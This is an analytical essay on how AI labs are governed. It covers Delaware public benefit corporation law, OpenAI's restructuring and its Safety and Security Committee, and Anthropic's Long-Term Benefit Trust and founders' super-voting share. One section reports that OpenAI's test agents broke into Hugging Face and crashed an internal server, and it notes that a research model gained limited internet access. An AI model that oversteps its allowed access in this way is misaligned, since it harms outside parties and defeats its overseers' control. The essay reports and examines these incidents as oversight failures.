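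The law does not set how much weight each interest should get. Directors meet their duty if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the earlier example, a lab worth $1 trillion could spend $10 billion on a precaution that would spare outsiders $30 billion of harm. The directors of a PBC could lawfully pay for the precaution even if it would never earn the money back. They could also lawfully refuse, because a sensible person might think the cost to shareholders too high.

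The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on its aims for the public benefit, how it measures progress and how well it has done. The directors choose the aims and the measures. Unless the charter requires it, the company does not have to publish the report or let anyone check it.

Only shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balance. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, that meant $10 billion of shares. At a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough. The people the company affects cannot bring such a suit, because under the statute directors owe them no duty.

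PBC status also leaves shareholders with their usual power to elect the board, so they can vote out directors they find too cautious. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote to drop the status, but since 2020 a PBC has been able to do so through an ordinary charter amendment, which usually takes the board's approval and a majority of the votes. The status therefore gives directors more freedom to protect outsiders, but only as long as whoever elects them approves.

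### How much an ordinary company could do

Weiss thinks even this freedom adds little, because courts already give directors of ordinary companies a lot of room to be careful. A shareholder who sued them would have to prove bad faith or an utterly irrational decision. Startups can also ask investors to promise in advance not to sue over particular kinds of decision, and Delaware's courts have upheld some of these promises. Venture capitalists rarely sue founders anyway, because other founders might then refuse their money.

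These protections are weakest when a board gives up profit openly. A promise not to sue does not cover directors who deliberately sacrifice shareholders' money. Some of the scholars Weiss cites think that courts cannot enforce the duty to shareholders unless directors admit to ignoring it, but a lab that wants to warn the public about a dangerous model may have to admit that. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at craigslist, the classified advertising site. The founders said it protected the site's public-spirited culture, but the judge held that this did not justify it in a for-profit corporation. Directors of a PBC could make that argument much more safely. Venture capitalists' reluctance to sue also protects directors less once a lab sells shares to the public, since most public shareholders don't need founders' goodwill.

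Not For Private Gain made the opposite complaint, that a PBC's duty to the public is "toothless". Weiss agrees that nobody has reported a Delaware lawsuit to enforce that duty, but says any company can write stronger protections into its charter or contracts, such as an outside body's veto over model releases. He concedes that shareholders of an ordinary company might challenge such a veto as a breach of the directors' duties, though he expects them to lose.

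PBC status makes that challenge even harder, so it is worth having if a lab also adopts a veto or another strong protection. Without one, PBC status mostly protects directors who already want to be careful.

### The conditions OpenAI accepted

OpenAI adopted stronger protections because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on them. Kathy Jennings of Delaware reviewed the recapitalization plan for a year with help from an investment bank, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta of California set out his conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

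The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. Investors and employees exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent. Other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also holds Class N shares, which let it choose the company's directors no matter how small its ordinary stake becomes.

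| | Any Delaware PBC, unless its charter differs | OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors | Shareholders | The Foundation |
| Who can remove directors | Shareholders | The Foundation, or shareholders with two-thirds of the votes |
| What directors weigh on safety | Shareholders' finances, people affected and the public benefit | Only the mission |
| Progress reports | To shareholders, every two years | To the public, every year |
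| Independent directors | No requirement | A majority |

The Foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission and any sale of the company or its material assets. With a few exceptions, it can block the company from issuing new shares that carry votes for directors.

The shareholders' power to remove directors is a limited threat to the Foundation. At the October 2025 stakes, a removal that the Foundation opposed would need support from holders of about 90 percent of the other shares, including Microsoft. Not For Private Gain adds that shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

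### Decisions about safety

Under the strictest condition, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If they treated the $10 billion precaution as a safety issue, they could not reject it on the grounds that it would cost investors money.

The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand precautions or stop a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards for acceptable risk. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

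The conditions count everything the committee decides as a safety issue, but the committee's powers come partly from a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not published. A Pentagon contract or a campaign against a safety law could affect outsiders as much as a new model does, but directors could weigh profit in either case if they classed it as ordinary business. Not For Private Gain criticizes the conditions for not explicitly covering lobbying.

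As under the profit cap, directors might also want the nonprofit to be rich so that it can further the mission. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and technical work on making society more resilient to AI, and a profitable release would help pay for this.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would require growth of about 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards speed when caution might be better for the public. Because the payout depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, the warrant rewards lasting success more than haste, but directors who believe they are in a race may see little difference between the two.

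The conditions also do not make the Foundation's control permanent. Its board may give up the Class N shares, which give the Foundation its power over the company's directors. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the deal, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to ask a court to stop it.

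### The same people on both boards

The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, but its own directors would mostly be replacing themselves. When the new structure took effect, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. The overlap does have one advantage, which is that directors who sit on the company's board learn about its plans early and do not have to rely on a summary from managers.

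However, people who have just approved a product as directors of the company are unlikely to object to it as directors of the Foundation. Not For Private Gain argues that if they feel loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's special powers will mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI considered such powers in February 2025 to fend off a hostile bid from Musk.

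The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had not named one by September 2026, about a month before the deadline, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince in July, but they joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Even with a second Foundation-only director, the directors who sit on both boards would easily outvote the two who do not.

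### Too little control or too much

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, expects the Foundation not to use its powers. Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* gives his argument that it will behave like an ordinary corporate foundation, which does some good work but exists to advance the company's interests. He also expects it to side with management in shareholder votes. If so, OpenAI's executives would face little pressure from either the Foundation or the investors. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company.

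That overstates the past, since the nonprofit's directors did dismiss Altman in 2023, but Weissman's written statement is mainly about what happened afterwards. He proposed that the attorneys general dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to new charities, which could have spent $130 billion without worrying about OpenAI's interests. But unless one of them also took over the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, outsiders would have had only the weak protection that any PBC offers.

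Not For Private Gain called the outcome much better than OpenAI's first plan, but still considers it a loss for the public. The mission used to come first in every decision, but now it must come first only in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit has also lost its special right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI.

Fried and Reiter, by contrast, worry that the new structure does little to prevent another crisis like that of November 2023, because the Foundation can still override investors, who cannot dismiss it. Weissman may still be right that the Foundation will rarely use its powers, since most of its directors help run the company and have little reason to want a crisis.

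OpenAI argues that ordinary shares let it raise capital and attract staff while the nonprofit keeps control. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused critics of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable aims. By September 2026, the Foundation held a stake worth almost $200 billion but planned to spend only about $1 billion in its first year of large-scale giving.

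### Whether anyone has used the powers

The Safety and Security Committee has done more than its critics expected. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does not approve whatever managers propose. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why, so some of the delays may have happened before the 2025 conditions.

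The committee's role is less clear in OpenAI's most serious known accident, when its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Not For Private Gain pieced together the events from OpenAI's reports and the press. On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

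Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's power to stop a release would not have helped, because the agents did the damage before OpenAI released the model. It could have demanded safer testing if it had known about the problem. Kolter and his colleagues work part-time, and *Not For Private Gain* found no evidence that the Foundation had a chief executive or any staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

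OpenAI then slowed development several times. In early August it paused some work on a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18 it announced a broader slowdown, which Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources to safety. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

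In September, OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a further pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

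These decisions put OpenAI at a disadvantage against its competitors. It is unclear whether the Foundation deserves credit for them, because in September Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose when the committee had used its authority. Managers may have acted on their own, as the managers of an ordinary company might have after an accident that the victim had reported to the police. The committee could also have influenced them without giving an order, if they expected it to block Astra anyway. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the committee's decisions in its annual mission report, which it had not produced by September.

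### If OpenAI goes public

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to regulators but had not decided when to sell shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By September, press reports suggested the offering would come in 2027 or sooner.

The attorneys general's conditions don't end the Foundation's control when OpenAI goes public, but Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's right to approve safety decisions would survive. The committee's right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company that neither has published. A prospectus would probably have to describe these arrangements, since investors would want to know who could stop the company's most valuable products. Outsiders might therefore learn more from the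 prospectus than they have from the memoranda.

### xAI drops its status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had dropped the status by May 9, 2024, about ten weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce the change, and the public learned of it more than a year later.

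No nonprofit or trust could veto changes to xAI's mission, so its public benefit status lasted only as long as the people in control wanted it. Investors and employees who relied on that status had no safeguards comparable to those at OpenAI, where the Foundation would have to approve giving up the status and California's attorney general would get advance notice.

It is unclear whether dropping benefit corporation status affected how xAI behaved. Musk was in charge before and after, and a benefit corporation's directors have so much discretion that he could probably have made the same decisions under either form. But the change did remove the directors' duty to consider people outside the company, which was one of the few grounds on which a shareholder could have objected.

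### Who can enforce a lab's mission

The shareholders who can enforce a PBC's duty to balance interests mostly bought their shares to make money, so they are more likely to complain that directors gave up too much profit than too little. If a PBC went public, a campaign group could buy $2 million of shares and sue to defend the mission, but it would still have to overcome the wide discretion that the law gives directors.

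Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor. He had given about $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a jury took two hours to reject his claims on May 18, 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the jurors found only that Musk had sued after the three-year deadline, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Microsoft, which Musk had accused of helping OpenAI, won on the same ground.

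Both sides have claimed more than the verdict supports. The verdict form covered only the deadline, according to The Decoder (2026). Yet William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the jury had found that Musk's accusations were "stories, not facts", the Daily Journal reports. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when. He said he would appeal.

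Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that donors are unreliable enforcers. They may notice a change of direction too late, or hesitate to sue while they still hope to influence the organisation. Musk also owned a competing lab, so he would have gained from crippling OpenAI whether or not that helped the public.

The attorneys general have achieved far more, helping to stop OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control and obtaining conditions that no shareholder or donor had won. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, but only the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people, can remove her. Bonta can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his office's consent.

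The state attorneys general may still struggle to check whether OpenAI keeps its promises. Their offices can meet senior executives every quarter, but they depend on OpenAI for most of what they learn. They must also judge whether a safety decision was reasonable, a technical question that few state lawyers can answer without help.

The state attorneys general's authority over OpenAI also depends on its origins as a charity. Attorneys general supervise nonprofits but not PBCs. They could set conditions on OpenAI because it was changing a structure that held charitable assets. When xAI gave up its public benefit status, it had no nonprofit parent for an attorney general to protect.

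## Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent either, so it did not have to satisfy an attorney general before it sold shares to the public. Its mission guardians include the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trust elects most of the company's board but has no claim on its profits. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it also gave seven of its founders joint control of a single share that can outvote all other shareholders on most questions.

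### A shareholder that cannot profit

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* begins with people outside the company, who have no contract with it and so cannot charge it for harm. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on these people, good and bad, before the law adapted. Being a public benefit corporation would not make its directors accountable to anyone who wanted them to protect the public, so Anthropic created a new kind of shareholder.

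The trust is a purpose trust with five trustees. It holds Class T stock, which carries the power to elect and remove some directors but no right to profits. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic. They must use their powers to make sure the company responsibly balances its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They therefore may not ignore shareholders completely, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' finances when they decide on safety.

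A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue neglectful trustees, so someone else has to enforce it. Lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust wrote in 2023 that the company can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Outsiders cannot enforce it, although the trust exists largely for their benefit.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events rather than everyday business. For example, they would make sure that executives had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks and protect those models from foreign governments, rather than put being first to market above everything else. The trust does this mainly by choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important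 decisions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the charter in force that autumn gave the trust a weaker power. Anthropic had to notify it in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust would then have to rely on its directors to stop those actions.

### A majority that lasted about a month

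The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic said it chose to wait because young companies often work best with few people in charge, and because a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untested design. At the same time, it created a board seat for its newer investors to fill.

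The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, in 2024. It elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. According to *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, the trust reached a majority on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became its fourth director on a board of seven. The trust had also elected Chris Liddell, an official in the first Trump White House.

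Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, about six weeks before the company went public. The trust had elected three of the six remaining directors. The others were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' choice. For at least four months, then, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the directors but had chosen only half. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei, with the support of Daniela Amodei and Razavi, could have approved the release of a model that the trust's three directors opposed.

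The trust could have ended this at any time by filling the seat. But the vacancy is a reason to doubt that the trustees were using even their most basic power with much urgency, even though investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion that May.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees were to serve one-year terms and elect their successors. One, Paul Christiano, had founded a research centre on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Another, Jason Matheny, ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Both left within about a year.

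Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on health care in poorer countries. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined later. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fourth trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in October, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

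The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move shows a gap in the ban on financial interests, even if he was independent as a trustee. A trustee who owns no shares can still hope for a senior job at Anthropic, which can pay extremely well. Barring trustees from working for the company for several years after they leave the trust would close the gap.

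The four current trustees know a good deal about public health, security, economics and running large scientific projects. None has made a career of AI safety, although Anthropic's prospectus lists it first among the expertise trustees are meant to have. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A trustee who wanted to challenge Anthropic's own tests of a dangerous model would need help with computer science comparable to the help Bernanke had from his large staff of economists at the Federal Reserve.

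The trustees now comment in public, in a section of about two pages at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Anthropic intends to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC, but the company also sets the goals that the report measures it against.

### What investors bought

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, including money from a private sale held at the same time. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, seven percent above the $83 offer price.

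The buyers got very little control. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | Together, 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
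| T | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company whose members are seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters, including some changes to the trust | No |

Shareholders decide most matters in the general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Investors no longer have a separate seat, so the founders can now fill all three. According to the prospectus, holders of Class A shares generally cannot affect the result of any vote.

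Class N shares usually turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Google sold its stake, the new owners could vote, but their votes would come out of the same 49.9 percent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has also agreed to limit its stake to 12 percent. A fund that Anthropic set up for charitable gifts and for people harmed by AI holds about 5 percent of the company, also in non-voting Class N shares.

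In Hansmann's terms, Anthropic has separated control from earnings almost completely. The two shares that elect the whole board, Class T and Class F, pay their holders nothing. The founders still have a strong interest in profit because they also own ordinary shares, but the trustees have no such interest.

### Seven founders with one share

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported the plan in August 2026. Its sources said the purpose was to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. The founders had never had extra votes. In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change.

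The founders own the Class F share through a limited liability company whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic has also called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in how the company votes its share.

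If most of the founders agree, they cast the whole 50.1 percent together. If they cannot form a majority, their votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose a fraction p of the Class A votes supports a proposal. The total support, as a percentage of the general vote, is then

50.1 + 49.9p, if most of the founders are in favour

49.9p, if most of them are against

100p, if they have no majority

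The first is always more than half and the second always less, so Class A shareholders decide only in the third case. Seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, but if one left, the remaining six could.

The founders also hold about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, which adds at least five percentage points to their 50.1 percent of the vote. They have each promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, but the Class F share keeps its full vote however little they own. They may also keep the votes attached to shares they give away. Rijo found that two charities holding Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei the permanent right to vote those shares.

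Owning less of the company should make the founders more willing to pay for safety. In the earlier example, a founder with 40 percent of the lab would support a $10 billion precaution only if they cared about a stranger losing $1 million at least as much as losing about $170,000 themselves. Each Anthropic founder owns about 1.4 percent, which lowers that threshold to about $7,000. It would drop to about $1,400 if the founder gave away 80 percent of their shares. The last drop may be smaller in practice, because a founder who has promised shares to a favourite cause will still want them to be valuable.

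Control by seven people also has an advantage over control by one. If Dario Amodei lost his judgement in old age, as Sumner Redstone may have at Viacom, the other six could outvote him, whereas nobody could outvote the founder at Meta or SpaceX.

The Class F share expires if the founders' company goes 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in it. This limit is weaker than the one Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend because it depends on departures and has no fixed date. The founders could keep control for decades, and that control could become more concentrated as they leave. If only three remained and two were enough for a majority, the Amodei siblings could together control more than half of the general vote. Each founder may also name a ranked list of successors, which Anthropic keeps confidential, so the public cannot know who might later help cast these votes.

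### Who can do what

The trust and the founders each have powers the other lacks, and some decisions need both. The combinations below assume that all seven seats are filled. For a sale or a change to the charter, they also assume Delaware's default voting requirements, though a company can add to these.

| Decision | Votes needed | Smallest coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the chief executive | Four of seven directors | The trust's four directors, or the founders' three and one of the trust's |
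| Sell the company in a merger | Four directors and a majority of the general vote | The founders, their three directors and one of the trust's |
| Amend the charter | The same, plus a majority of any class whose own rights would suffer | The same, plus the holders of that class |
| Change the trust by agreement | The trustees, with either the board or the other shareholders (2023 terms) | The trustees and four directors |
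| Change or end the trust against the trustees' wishes | Founders' and employees' votes | The founders and enough employees |

To replace Dario Amodei, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elected, or remove any who refused and appoint others. The founders could not prevent this with their 50.1 percent, because shareholders do not vote on who runs the company. This is the biggest difference from SpaceX, where Musk's votes protect his job.

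The trust's power over its four seats may have limits. The prospectus says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors. Before the offering, the trust was also party to a confidential voting agreement. loops thought this agreement might oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways. A condition on even one seat would matter, because four is the smallest majority on a board of seven. If the trust needed someone else's approval for one of its four directors, it could freely choose only three. Whoever held the right of approval could leave the seat empty by rejecting every candidate, or insist on a director who would side with the founders on important votes.

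A merger needs the board's approval before shareholders can vote on it. The founders can block any merger by voting against it. The trust can block one only if all four of its directors vote against it, since the founders' three directors need just one more vote for a majority. A buyer could instead make an offer directly to shareholders, but even if every holder of Class A shares accepted, the buyer would have only 49.9 percent of the general vote and could not elect any directors.

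The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Musk could drop that status at xAI without anyone else's consent, but Anthropic's founders would need the support of at least one of the trust's directors. Delaware law also gives each class of stock a separate vote on charter amendments that would damage its own rights, so the founders cannot cancel the trust's power to elect directors on their own. Class A shareholders have the same protection, but only for the rights attached to their shares, so they could not use it to stop Anthropic from changing its mission.

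These rules give the trust a strong position as long as it exists, which makes the last row of the table the most important.

### From an investors' switch to a founders' switch

From the start, Anthropic intended shareholders to be able to overrule the trustees in the end. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment and said such designs are rarely right the first time. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected less need to experiment and higher stakes later.

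Critics found this alarming. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The complaint about secrecy was fair, but a supermajority of shareholders can be hard to assemble, and the trustees might have achieved a good deal before one formed.

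Anthropic's charter, as loops examined it in October 2026, gave shareholders no way to override the trust. Shareholders could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock, so any power to override the trustees had to be in the separate trust agreement. Anthropic kept that agreement secret until October 26, when it filed the agreement with the prospectus for its public offering, more than three years after announcing the trust.

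In May 2026, Fried and Reiter praised the same power as a safeguard against another fight like the one at Ben & Jerry's. They called it a "kill switch" because shareholders could also use it to remove the directors the trust had chosen. They expected any future company with mission guardians to copy it.

The Class F share has changed who can use the switch. Before the offering, the founders had no extra votes and owned only a small part of the company, so most of any supermajority had to come from other shareholders. Now outside investors cannot reach half of the general vote without the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' role explains why they get Class E shares when they already own ordinary shares. An employee who joins a rival loses the Class E shares, so a competitor cannot gain influence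 over the trust by hiring Anthropic's staff.

Fried and Reiter's argument therefore needs revising. Suppose the trustees want to withdraw a profitable model. If the founders and employees strongly object, they can threaten to end the trust, which should restrain the trustees much as Fried and Reiter hoped. But if the founders agree with the trustees and only outside investors object, the investors can do nothing except sell their shares. Their only remaining protection is that the founders' own stake would lose value too.

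### Whether the founders needed more protection

In its prospectus, Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report). The company has also long warned that authoritarian governments or other dangerous people might gain control of powerful AI, and the Class F share makes a hostile takeover practically impossible.

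But the trust had already made a takeover very difficult. Investors who bought every ordinary share could have elected at most three of the seven directors, and would have had to end the trust to elect the rest. The Class F share gives the founders those three seats and a veto over mergers. Its most valuable effect may be that it takes the power to end the trust away from outside investors. Whether this makes people outside the company safer depends on whether investors or founders are more likely to misuse that power.

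There are good reasons to fear investors more than the founders, since investors bought shares mainly to make money and many know little about AI. The founders left OpenAI to start a company with safety as its stated purpose, and they have promised to give away most of their wealth. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick profits, but objects that a few people's judgement about safety and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years.

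That objection is most serious when the founders are wrong. When they and the trustees agree, the trust changes little, because the founders would have done the right thing anyway. Outsiders need the trust most when the founders want to release something dangerous, perhaps because they sincerely believe a less careful rival will otherwise release it first. The founders would then have the strongest reason to end the trust, and they might gain a great deal from ending it. If the four seats then passed to the general vote, the founders would choose the entire board.

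According to Mowshowitz, the founders would need employees' votes to end the trust, so it is safer than it would be if they could end it alone. Employees might back the trustees because they know the test results and worry about AI. But they also own shares and answer to managers, which gives them reasons to side with the founders, and they may trust founders they know over trustees they have hardly met. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees sided with Altman against the directors.

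Anthropic has given much the same coalition that defeated OpenAI's board a lawful way to overrule the trustees. This is an improvement in one respect, because employees would not have to threaten to leave and destroy the company. The trustees could also try to persuade the coalition, which OpenAI's directors barely attempted. They would probably lose if they dismissed Amodei with a vague statement about his candour, but they might win if they published test results showing that he had hidden a danger.

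Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when Anthropic's mission and commercial interests conflict. The trust's directors can say no to the founders quickly, because a board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon and a vote to end the trust would take longer. The refusal would last only if enough employees supported it or the founders accepted it.

### After the founders

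If the Class F share expired, the holders of Class A shares would then elect three directors and could block mergers, while the trust would still elect the other four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

Anthropic has prepared for this by making its board harder to replace. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third of the board up for election each year. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this system because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's stock disappears or passes to somebody who does not share the mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but these leave them wide discretion.

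For now the founders have a role even in the parts of the company that the trust might be expected to dominate. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee is more independent of the founders. In October its two members were Narasimhan and Liddell, whom the trust had elected and who had made their careers outside AI.

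## Whether formal control holds against suppliers of money, computing power and labour

Zinner reports that after Anthropic's public offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company, more than the 12 percent limit Amazon had accepted but could waive. Amazon's shares carry no general vote, so it appears in none of the coalitions in the table of Anthropic's decisions, even though Anthropic depends on it for computing power.

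Weiss thinks formal powers matter but can mislead. He would ask who is most indispensable to a lab, because anyone who can withdraw money, computing power or labour can put pressure on the people with the votes. People who design boards and trusts, by contrast, assume that votes decide who controls a lab. So when OpenAI planned its restructuring, the Not For Private Gain campaign insisted that the nonprofit keep the power to dismiss directors and executives.

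### How a guardian comes to give way

Venture capitalists usually invest in stages, so a startup has to ask for more money as its cash runs out. An investor who dislikes the startup's plans can refuse to fund the next round, and other investors may then hesitate because they assume the first one knows something bad. A company that supplies a lab's computers has similar power, as does a famous founder whose departure would leave investors with a business worth little.

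Weiss shows that such pressure can defeat even a perfect guardian, who wants only what is best for society. Suppose releasing a product would bring society a net benefit of V, and adding a safety feature would raise that benefit by 10 but make the product slightly less profitable. The lab is almost out of cash, and its investor threatens to let it close unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the lab closes, society gets a benefit of 0.

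| Benefit without the feature (V) | Benefit with the feature | What the guardian does if free to choose | What the guardian does under threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing | Releases nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Releases it with the feature | Lets the lab close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Releases it with the feature | Releases it without the feature | 10 |

For any V, the loss is

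max(V + 10, 0) − max(V, 0)

When V is 5, the guardian gives in even if it is neither corrupt nor timid, because a flawed product that does some good is better than no product.

Rivals can make this pressure worse. Suppose the lab's product would do a net harm of 5, but closing the lab would send its staff to a less careful company whose product would do a net harm of 8. The guardian might then release the lab's product as the lesser evil. OpenAI's directors faced a similar choice in 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire the company's staff.

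But carrying out the threat would also hurt the investor. If its stake would be worth $10 billion after a hasty release, $9 billion after a careful one and nothing if the lab closed, it would do better to fund the careful release than withdraw its money and force the lab to close. A guardian who knows this can refuse to give in to the threat.

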